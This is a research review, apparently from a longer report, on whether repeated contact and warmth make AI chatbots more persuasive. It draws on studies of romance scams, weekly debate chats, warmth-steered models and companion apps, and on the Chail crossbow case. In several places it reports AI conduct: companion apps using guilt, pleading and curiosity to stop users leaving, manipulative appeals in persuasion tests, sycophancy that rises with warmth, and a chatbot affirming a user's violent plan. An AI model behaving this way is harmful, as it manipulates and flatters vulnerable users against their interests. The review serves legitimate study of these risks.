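Gressel and colleagues also found that commercial safeguards did little to stop AI models from posing as people or to detect friendly conversations that set up a scam. Anthropic told Greenberg that the model used in the experiment was no longer available and that the company had since added new fraud-detection systems. It also said its newer Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. OpenAI and Google did not respond.

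Anthropic calculates such rates from conversations between the model and a simulated user, so they measure the model's behaviour, not how many people it could persuade. The researchers answered that the 97% probably applies to complete scams, including the appeal to invest, which are much easier to recognise than the weeks of ordinary friendly chat before that appeal.

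## Four weekly AI conversations, and why longer persuasion experiments are few

The seven-day experiment measured trust only once. To find out whether an AI's influence grows with each conversation, researchers have to ask the same questions after every session. An Italian project called Talk2AI did this in spring 2025, over four weekly conversations.

### How Talk2AI worked

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) had a final sample of 770 adults from a survey company's panel. Each person discussed one topic with one AI model throughout the study. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and maths anxiety, and the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

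Participants opened each conversation with at least 50 words on their own view, and each side sent ten messages. Early on, participants could choose ready-made replies to ask the AI for more detail, tell it that it was wrong or ask whether it was sure. The software also added hidden instructions for the AI to the participants' messages. The first was to point out any fallacies in the person's arguments. Later ones were to keep its replies to about 100 words and never to let the person change the subject.

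After each conversation, participants answered four questions on a scale up to 100. They rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion, and how much it had felt like talking to a human. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a charity related to the topic.

Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 (31%) completed all four conversations, and 770 of them passed quality checks. The 814 had 3,256 of the 5,214 recorded conversations, so the other 1,830 people averaged about one each. Most of those who left probably did so after one conversation or none. If a persuader lost people at this rate, those who stayed would have to agree more than three times as often as people asked on the first day for the extra weeks to increase the total number who agreed.

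### Whether the effect grew from week to week

The dataset paper does not report whether people's opinions changed more or less as the weeks went on. The same group's analysis, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It describes "longitudinal inertia", meaning that people's answers tended to stay near where they started. The typical answer moved up or down by about 10 points from one session to the next. People who began highly convinced of their arguments rarely became much less so. Ratings shifted more for opinion change and for how human the AI seemed.

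The main text gives no averages for each week, so it does not show whether the effect grew, levelled off or shrank. To track how individuals changed, Carrillo and colleagues sorted the answers into five bands, one of which runs from 60 to 90. Someone whose conviction fell steadily from 85 to 65 would stay in that band, so a modest downward trend could look like inertia.

A bigger problem is that nobody rated their conviction before the first conversation. Stable ratings over the four weeks could mean that the AI had no effect, or that the first conversation had a large effect and the other three added nothing. The published results fit both explanations. The wording of the question was also ambiguous. Because people wrote out their view afresh each week, "initial arguments" could mean the ones they had made half an hour earlier, so someone who had changed their mind in the first week might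 report being fully convinced of the new view in the second.

The dataset paper prints one participant's answers as an example, and they show how hard the ratings are to interpret. This person was 100% convinced of their initial arguments but also rated the change in their opinion at 50. Both could be true if the conversation had supplied new reasons for the same view. The person's written opinion begins with a textbook definition of climate change and then lists causes, so it may have been copied.

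Differences between people were large and persistent. The characteristics and conversation features in the researchers' statistical model explained 17% of the variation in self-reported opinion change. Giving each participant a personal baseline raised this to 55%. People who already trusted AI models reported more change, which is the basis for the title's claim about susceptible people. But this is a correlation between two self-reported measures, so it does not show that trust made people easier to persuade.

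### Debate instead of rapport

Even with weekly averages, Talk2AI would be weak evidence about relationships. Everyone talked to an AI about their topic every week, and no comparison group talked about something else or had only one conversation. We therefore can't separate the AI's influence from the effects of current news or of answering the same questions four times. The published data also cover only people who finished, who may have liked the conversations more than those who left.

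The models had no position to defend. In one published exchange, the AI told a participant that their points about health misinformation were valid, then argued that the problem went beyond the national health service. So someone who wrote in the first week that climate change was urgent and still thought so in the fourth had not necessarily resisted any persuasion.

The conversations also gave people little chance to form a friendship with the AI. Its first task was to find faults in what the person had written, the ready-made replies encouraged people to challenge the AI, and the ban on changing the subject ruled out most small talk. The AI never asked for the donation and nobody gave any money, so no conversion took place in the sense used here.

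### A month of checking the news with an AI

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked participants to judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Participants then discussed each item with a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to persuade them of the correct answer. Afterwards they judged new items alone. The 67 people in the analysis did this three times, two weeks apart.

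People's agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last, which seems to be the result most relevant to M. Rani and colleagues measured agreement by searching the transcripts for phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense", from a list that another AI model had drawn up. Nearly all of the statistically significant increase came between the first and second sessions, and the later rise was not significant. The paper elsewhere gives the starting figure as 23.0%.

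People may say "that makes sense" more often without being any easier to persuade. The AI's score for questioning people also fell, from 36.0% to about 25%, and it agreed with them slightly more. If the AI asks less and asserts more, people have more statements to agree with.

How far the conversations changed people's judgements is a better measure of persuasion. Talking to the AI raised accuracy by 22.4 percentage points in the first session, 15.3 in the second and 26.1 in the third. The researchers suggest that persuasion may have grown stronger over time, but people's accuracy at the start of the last session was 6.8 points lower than in the first, so they had more room to improve. Together, these differences put their accuracy after talking to the AI about three points below the first session's level, and the same calculation puts the second session nearly four points below it. Since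 the AI always argued for the correct answer, these figures are no evidence that people followed it more as the month went on.

The persuasion rate also had little room to grow. Over the whole study, people who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and even a rate of 100% would have been only 1.2 times as high.

The study's main finding concerns dependence. People were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first when they judged new items alone just after using the AI. Their accuracy at the start of a session, before they used the AI, did not fall significantly. Tiredness could explain part of this difference, and the study had no group that did the same task without AI.

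Rani and colleagues also compared what people wrote about the AI in the first and last sessions. They classed 27% as having moved from scepticism towards confidence in the AI, 21% as increasingly dependent on it and 12% as increasingly sceptical. These groups are not entirely distinct, because the paper illustrates both growing scepticism and growing dependence with the same participant's remark about having been "fairly passive".

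### Five conversations in one sitting

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also studied repeated interactions, but each participant had all five conversations in one sitting. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

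In the experiment that compared AI and human advisers, people learned the correct answer after each conversation. When the AI disagreed with them in the first conversation, it won them over 83% of the time. After four conversations in which it had been right, it did so 90% of the time, not a significant increase. For human advisers, the figures were 50% and 51%. An AI that had been right only half the time succeeded in 55% of final conversations. The researchers conclude that trust in AI "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained".

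One exploratory comparison does suggest a gain. The AI had argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last, which made the first-conversation success rate too high for a fair comparison. Among more similar cases, success rose from 74% in the first conversations to 90% in the last, or 1.2 times. This difference was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers used all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the AI was right.

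Without feedback, people followed a consistently wrong AI about as readily as a consistently right one. In romance-baiting, fake profits serve as feedback that the adviser was right.

The transcripts also provide limited evidence about rapport. AI advisers that flattered the person in their opening message were more likely to succeed, but personal engagement, such as asking about the person's life, was not reliably linked to success. The researchers did not assign either tactic at random, and five minutes is too short for much rapport to develop.

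### Why there are few longer experiments

Jones and colleagues write that no study of AI persuasion had systematically investigated the role of repeated interaction. Some other work from 2026 follows people for weeks, but with different aims. For example, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) had 22 people chat with an AI called Day over several weeks to study how much control each side had over the conversation.

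Ethics is probably the hardest obstacle to remove. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, states that researchers cannot defend causing real harm in an experiment, which rules out the requests that matter most in scams. Deception also becomes harder to undo as contact goes on. Jones's team could correct five false arguments by giving participants a list of the right answers, but a list cannot undo the fondness someone has developed over a month for a person who does not exist. This is partly why the seven-day experiment stopped when it did.

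Protecting participants' privacy can also weaken the relationship under study. The Day study told participants to chat as if they were in a coffee shop where anyone could overhear, because other people might read the messages. This advice is sensible, but it discourages self-disclosure.

Dropout is the next difficulty. About 73% of participants completed the month-long misinformation study, close to the rate in the seven-day experiment but far above Talk2AI's 31%. Some people do continue without extra pay. Participants in the Day study chatted for about five times the required total of 40 minutes.

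Cost is not a major obstacle, at least if the multiplier is large. Participants in the Day study received about $28 each for eight chats, and those in the misinformation study received $27 each for three 40-minute sessions. Suppose that 2% of people agree to a cold request and 4% agree after eight chats. An experiment would need about 1,140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and paying the relationship group would cost about $32,000. If the chats raised agreement only to 2.4%, the experiment would need about 21,000 people in each group, and paying the relationship group would cost about $590,000. Using human persuaders would add hundreds of hours of work even to the smaller experiment.

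Researchers may be tempted to save money by using a smaller comparison group. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study of AI and political argument, the group without AI was too small to provide a reliable baseline for changes over time.

AI models can also be withdrawn before a study is finished, and changing models halfway through a campaign would in effect change the persuader. Jones's team used GPT-4.5 in its early experiments but switched to GPT-5 for the fourth because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% before. In the earlier experiments, the AI also gave up its assigned position more often as a sitting went on, but GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations.

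Chatbot companies already have records of people returning for months. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, argues that a shortage of such records is holding back research on how AI affects people over weeks and months. Giving researchers access would help, but ordinary chat records would not solve the problem of selection.

### What developers and government researchers test

The Google DeepMind study is the most detailed test run by a developer. It covered 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health with the AI for at least five exchanges. They then restated their opinion and could make two commitments, one in principle and one involving money. For public policy, these were signing a petition and donating. The company also used this method for the safety results it published with Gemini 3 Pro.

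The test also measured how often the AI used manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, these appeared in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The two versions often did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Counting manipulative messages over a month would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring what people did at the end.

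Developers also cannot easily replace human participants with simulated ones. In the same study, the AI used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently in conversation.

The experiments by Hackenburg, of the British government's AI Security Institute, also test single conversations. The table lists the length of contact and the time of the last measurement separately.

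| Work | Contact with the AI | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | One chat of at least five exchanges | Same sitting |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy opinions | One chat, 9 minutes on average | One month later |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | One chat, 7 minutes on average | Same sitting |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | One chat per issue, typically 14 minutes | Up to 10 months later |
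| Teng and colleagues, moral judgements | One brief chat | About two weeks later |
| Jones and colleagues | Five chats of up to 5 minutes in one sitting | Same sitting |
| Rani and colleagues | Three sessions over four weeks | End of each session |
| Carrillo and colleagues, Talk2AI | Four chats, one week apart | End of each session |

A follow-up after ten months measures how much of one conversation's effect remains, but not how much a second or a tenth conversation would have added. Google DeepMind's researchers list companionship and romance among the settings their method doesn't yet cover.

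## A month of daily conversations with relationship-seeking AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed people through far more conversations than the four in Talk2AI. The study recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers varied how relationship-seeking it was.

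### How the researchers set the AI's warmth

Kirk and colleagues altered the internal calculations of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to control how friendly it was. Instructing the model to be friendly would have been simpler, but a participant could have undone that by asking it to stop. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained one extra list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a cold one. Adding the vector partway through the model's calculations makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely.

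The warm replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and life experiences, and signs of personal interest in the user. The model also disclosed more about itself as a conversation went on, much as the students did in the "fast friends" procedure.

The five settings were full and half strength in each direction, plus the unaltered model. Warm models here are the two with the vector added, and cold models are the two with it subtracted. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of warmth rose steadily from the coldest setting to the warmest, and the replies stayed almost as coherent. The settings were also hard to override. When simulated users asked a steered model to become more or less friendly, its warmth changed by less than 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Similar requests cut the warmth of models given only written instructions by about 4 points.

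Each participant kept the same setting throughout. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters, such as health and relationships, or British policy. People chose from 25 subjects within their category. The researchers also randomized whether the model received summaries of earlier conversations or started afresh every day.

### Fading appeal

People rated the AI after every conversation and answered further questions at the end of each week. The table compares warm and cold models on scales from 0 to 100.

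| Rating | Warm minus cold, average over the month (points) | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 5.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Likeable | 7.4 | Lead shrank |
| Helpful | 0.2, not significant | No significant change |
| Felt understood by the AI | 10.3 | Fell with all models, faster with warm ones |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose with all models, faster with warm ones |
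| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 | No significant change after the first week |

The warm models' lead over the cold models in engagingness fell from 11 points to 4. Only about half of this fall came from people tiring of the warm models, whose ratings dropped by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from people growing to like the cold models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

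Personal conversations lost their appeal in a similar way. After the first session, people found them 2.7 points more engaging than political ones, but the average difference over the month was not significant. People also rated the AI as 4.3 points less helpful in personal conversations.

Engagement, attachment and the sense of the AI as a friend all peaked with warmth at half strength and were lower at full strength. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people become sceptical when a machine shows strong emotion or claims lived experience. They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with the vector at 27% strength, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the most effective setting.

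Memory made little difference. Participants noticed it, scoring the AI 83.6% on whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0% without memory. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the AI, or on most other measures, though it did move them 3.0 points towards seeing the AI as a friend. Memory may have had little effect because warm models seemed to know people personally even without it. Information about the participant also added very little in the political persuasion experiments described earlier.

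### Sadness at the end of the week

Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were finished for the week. Agreement rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all models, or about 6 points between the first and last weekly surveys. The rise was slightly steeper with warm models, and the published rates imply that the gap between warm and cold models widened by roughly 3 points over the same period.

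Most of the increase came in the last week, when people answered the same question as before but the conversations were about to end for good. They may have become steadily more attached, or they may have been attached for weeks but had little reason to feel sad on a Friday when the AI would be back on Monday. If the second explanation is right, a persuader who threatened to end the contact might get a strong reaction well before the month was over, though nobody has tested this.

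The relationship did not seem to deepen in other respects. People felt less connected to the AI and less understood by it over time, with ratings falling by 1.7 points a week. The sadness also did not seem to come from losing something that had helped. Warm models put people in a slightly better mood than cold ones straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, warm models had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. People who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.09 standard deviations) than those who had discussed politics.

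### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking an experience (enjoying it) from wanting it (being motivated to seek it out again). The two usually go together, but someone may check a phone more and more often while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking in each participant by ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was, and wanting by sadness at the end of the week.

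| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers call the 23.4% of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell a dependency profile. The evidence does not fully support that name, because the classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose ratings barely moved could fall into this group. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 42.5%. If the two had changed independently, 29% of participants would have had the dependency profile. The actual figure is lower, which means liking and wanting tended to move together.

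The comparison between models is more informative because the researchers randomly assigned participants to them. The dependency profile was about 5 percentage points more common among people who talked to a warm model than among those who talked to a cold one, or about one more person in every 20. It was about 8 points more common, or one more person in every 12, among people who had personal conversations with a warm model than among those who had political conversations with a cold one. Both differences come from an exploratory analysis with one-sided tests, so they need to be replicated.

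Participants also could not show their wanting as addicts might, by talking to the AI for hours every night, because they were in a paid study with a fixed schedule. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The review found that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but it did not find good evidence of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

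Another four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, did let people decide how much to use a chatbot. It randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The same selection problem makes it hard to interpret records of people who stay in touch with a scammer.

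Kirk and colleagues also found large differences between people. Those who already used AI heavily rated their sadness 11.4 points higher than those who had rarely or never used it, and their interest in future AI companionship 19.9 points higher. People with poorer social lives found the AI less engaging but were more interested in future companionship. These differences in ratings do not by themselves show that the warm models affected these groups more, because people who are already enthusiastic about AI may rate any model highly.

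### One session against twenty

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI. Pay was fixed, so anyone who accepted spent extra time without earning more. After a month of conversations, 43.9% accepted, compared with 28.0% after a single session.

Kirk and colleagues describe people as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month, but this is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two shares is 1.6. Counting everyone who dropped out during the month as not having said goodbye lowers the share after a month to about 39% and the ratio to 1.4. This is the closest the published results come to a relationship multiplier, but it is not one, because the researchers made the offer and the AI was not trying to persuade anyone to accept it.

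Repetition may not have caused the ratio either. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. People willing to sign up for 20 conversations with an AI may already have been fonder of chatbots.

Some evidence suggests that the goodbyes reflected attachment. People who said goodbye had rated their sadness at 65.6 on average, against 35.9 for those who left immediately. In the month-long study, people also tended to say goodbye more often to warmer models, and did so most often at moderate warmth. The single-session study showed no such trend. But many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, so warm and cold models did not differ significantly overall. The researchers think some of these people were curious about how such a formal system would respond. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest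 model, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

Beliefs about AI in general also changed. After a month, people who had talked to a warm model rated AI 4.93 points higher than the cold group on questions about whether it is really conscious or has feelings, although most still doubted it. In the single-session study, the difference was 0.63 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Interest in future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher with warm models after a month, but a single session had no detectable effect.

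Kirk and colleagues conclude that people extend their impression of one AI to AI in general only after repeated conversations. The timing of the questions allows another explanation, because the month-long group answered on the day of their last conversation, while the single-session group answered about a month after their only one. A single conversation might have shifted beliefs just as much for a day or two. The political experiments showed how much of one conversation's effect can disappear within a month. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group whose only conversation took place on the final day.

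A persuader who talks to someone every day until making a request benefits whether the effect builds up or each conversation only renews it, so this ambiguity matters less to a persuader than to a psychologist. But if each conversation only renews the effect, the persuader could get the same result by starting the day before the request.

Seeing the AI as a friend is a clearer example of an effect that did not take a month to develop. It was one of the largest effects of warmth in the trial and was already present at the first weekly survey, after five conversations. It could have formed on the first day, since nobody answered this question before that survey.

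### Did the AI change what people decided?

The trial also collected data on persuasion. In the political conversations, the AI was instructed to argue for a policy, and participants rated their support for it before and after. Weekly tasks covered moral dilemmas, giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, and staying in the study. Kirk and colleagues have reserved these results for a separate manuscript.

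Those results could be among the best available evidence on the multiplier M. Participants rated about 37,500 conversations, and if half were political, there are nearly 19,000 measurements of how far the AI moved someone's opinion. They could show whether the same AI is more persuasive on the twentieth day than on the first, and whether warmth affects this. But people chose their own subjects and may have started with the ones they cared about most, on which they would be hardest to persuade. The donation data would be even more useful, because they record decisions rather than just opinions.

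Of the published measures, reliance is the closest to compliance. It combines two statements, one about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. Warm models raised reliance by 2.7 points. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6 points, and this gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the last.

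The growing gap doesn't necessarily show that people become more willing to follow an AI's advice as they get to know it. A conversation about sleep or a difficult boss produces advice that someone can act on the same evening, which a debate about health service reform usually doesn't. The gap could also have grown because people in the political group relied on the AI less over time. And taking advice about one's own problem is very different from doing something because someone else wants it.

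Warmth does not necessarily make an AI more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured how a conversation with an AI assistant changed people's confidence in experts. Either a warm manner or contextual cues alone made the assistant less persuasive, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. The interaction was short, so this result does not rule out that warmth increases persuasion over several weeks.

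Steering the model towards warmth also made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users and affirm their views. Some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to warmth may therefore come from agreement. In five studies, one of them three weeks long, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*). Some romance-baiting victims also recalled that the scammer had seemed to agree with them about everything. Agreement may make someone pleasant to talk to, but a persuader eventually has to ask for something the other person was not already going to do.

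The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the trial's researchers work, studies persuasion and relationship-seeking separately. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) divides AI influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. M depends on how much relationship-seeking adds to persuasion.

If people agree because they like the AI, a persuader should ask early, because a warm model's appeal was greatest at the start. If they agree mainly because they see the AI as a friend, there is little reason to wait longer than a week. A full month would seem to help only a persuader who relies on people's reluctance to lose contact, though the extra distress in this trial was small.

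Waiting also risks people dropping out. About 90% of the people who signed up completed the month, far more than in Talk2AI, and those with warm models were no more likely to stay than those with cold ones. But the researchers paid people to continue, as in the seven-day experiment, and the payments could easily have hidden a difference.

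## Companion apps: whether attachment turns into compliance

Kirk and colleagues paid people to keep talking to an AI, but users of companion apps return without being paid. These apps are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, puts the number of users at 28 million for Character.AI and 2.5 million for Replika, two of the best-known apps. If attachment makes people more willing to do what a partner asks, the effect should be easiest to see in these users.

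### How attachment develops

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied people who already had a companion on Replika or Character.AI as they got to know a new chatbot. The new chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had a short instruction to listen and respond, and could draw on earlier chats. Participants talked to it once a week for four weeks. After each chat, they rated it on the same questions they had already answered about their own companion. The table shows how far the new chatbot's ratings fell below the companion's, on scales from 1 to 7.

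| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Feeling that the chatbot is irreplaceable | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Depth of self-disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Expected distress at going without it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Attachment to the new chatbot dropped in the second week and then recovered, and most of the study's 22 measures followed a similar pattern. Hwang and colleagues conclude that people can develop companionship in as few as four conversations. But the gap in attachment was already small after one conversation and only 0.06 points smaller after four. They also found that people's ratings of their own companion strongly predicted their ratings of the new chatbot, so much of the attachment may have been a habit people already had. Expected distress at going without the chatbot, which is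 central to attachment, hardly changed.

Of the 110 people who completed the first week, 84 completed the fourth. If those who left had liked the chatbot less, their departure could explain part of the recovery. The chatbot made no requests, so the study cannot show whether the more attached participants would have been more compliant.

### When a companion asks someone to stay

Researchers have measured one kind of request that companion apps make, which is for users to keep talking after saying goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times for each app.

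In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic, such as guilt or a hint at something the user would miss, to delay the user's departure. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never used these tactics. These were new accounts or fresh conversations, so the tactics appeared before a bond had formed.

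In three other sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a goodbye. If users of the five apps said goodbye equally often, these tactics would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The tactics would probably reach the most engaged users more often, because longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges (the neutral reply was slightly different from the first experiment's) and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

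| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

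Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell, but the most effective one worked by arousing curiosity, which requires no affection. Guilt did not explain the effect of any tactic. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. Staying another minute to finish a conversation is only a very weak form of compliance.

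Another experiment, with 1,160 people, comes closer to testing the multiplier M. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot for 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The chatbot then gave either the neutral reply or the promise of one more thing. The promise kept people longer after both the short and the long conversations, and the ten extra minutes made no detectable difference to its effect.

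The tactic therefore works without a long relationship. A difference of ten minutes is too small to show whether a long relationship would strengthen it. The researchers suggest that guilt and obligation might have more effect after much longer or more intimate contact. The plea that the chatbot needs the user was the least effective among strangers, but it might work much better on someone who has spent a year looking after a companion.

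### Following a chatbot's advice

Advice is a better test of compliance than a goodbye, because following it means doing something outside the conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice.

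In the control group, 59.5% also reported following advice, although their chatbot was not instructed to give any. Some may have followed easy advice about a hobby, and others may have tended to answer yes to the question. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better measure of what the personal conversation added than the 75.6%. Nobody checked whether people had done what they reported.

More than 60% of people reported following the advice even when it was high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. For the most severe problems, the figure was 62%. But people had chosen the problem themselves and had presumably wanted help with it. Compliance could be much lower when the chatbot raises a subject the person doesn't want to act on.

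The first-conversation rate was already 75.6%, so M for this kind of advice cannot exceed 1.3. Luettgau and colleagues also gave some models detailed information about the person, which a companion would normally learn over time. This raised advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%, a factor of 1.06.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, analysed data from 992 people who talked to an AI for advice about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The AI had a memory of earlier sessions in one group, a profile of each person from a questionnaire in another, and neither in the control group.

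In the control group, people's reported willingness to act on the advice rose by 0.08 points per session, or about a third of a point between the first day and the last. That is roughly a third of the amount one person's answers ordinarily vary from day to day. Closeness to the AI grew by about 0.6 points over the same period. It grew at much the same rate in all three groups, so the AI did not need to remember people for them to feel closer to it.

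After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the AI's advice, by 0.34 and 0.39 points. The researchers suggest that an AI may seem intrusive if it appears to know someone before they have built rapport. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the AI with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. Its instructions on how to personalise replies may have been enough to put people off.

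The same people answered every day, so the rise in willingness cannot come from less willing people dropping out. But the topic changed each day, so the later advice may have been easier to follow. Willingness was also self-reported, so it may not match what people would actually do.

Akbulut and colleagues did test behaviour. Participants chose which of an AI's suggested uses for a household item to accept, believing that part of their bonus depended on picking plausible ones. The three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions. But as in the seven-day experiment, nobody took the test on the first day, so there is no baseline to compare the result with.

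No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to receive the same recommendation either as new users of a companion app or after months of use. Comparing existing users with newcomers would not be a good substitute because of selection bias, since a sample of existing users leaves out people who quit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Of the 439 who answered a later survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether.

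Some evidence also suggests that people can follow a programme without any bond. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared versions of a chatbot that coached people to be physically active. People kept exercising whether or not the chatbot was empathetic. Their average intention to follow its suggestions was between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5 with every version. Intention tended to rise over time with the empathetic chatbot and fall with the unempathetic one, but these changes were small and uncertain.

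### *R v Chail*

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged many messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out the chronology in detail.

Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. Between February and April he applied for military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and didn't join Replika until 2 December, so the companion cannot have given him the idea. He was arrested 23 days after joining.

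It could still have strengthened his resolve. When he told Sarai he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him, he was looking for approval, and he often got it. On 22 December he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him it would be all right. A psychiatrist instructed by the prosecution thought its support might have reinforced his intentions. Another, who treated him, thought his loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to such encouragement. Chail said the prospect of being united with Sarai after death had been quite a big motive.

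But the chatbot also told Chail, on 11 December, nine days after he joined, that his purpose was to live. Two months after his arrest, he told the police that he had remembered this in the castle grounds and decided to give himself up. A defendant has an obvious reason to say that he changed his mind, but the judge accepted the explanation. If it is correct, his surrender is the clearest example of him doing what the companion told him.

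The judge found that Chail was psychotic by the time of the offences, having become so in September at the earliest, and that he believed he was talking to an angel through the chatbot. But the judge also found that the idea of killing the Queen predated the illness. Chail received a nine-year sentence with a further five years on licence, and was to stay in a secure hospital until he was well enough for prison.

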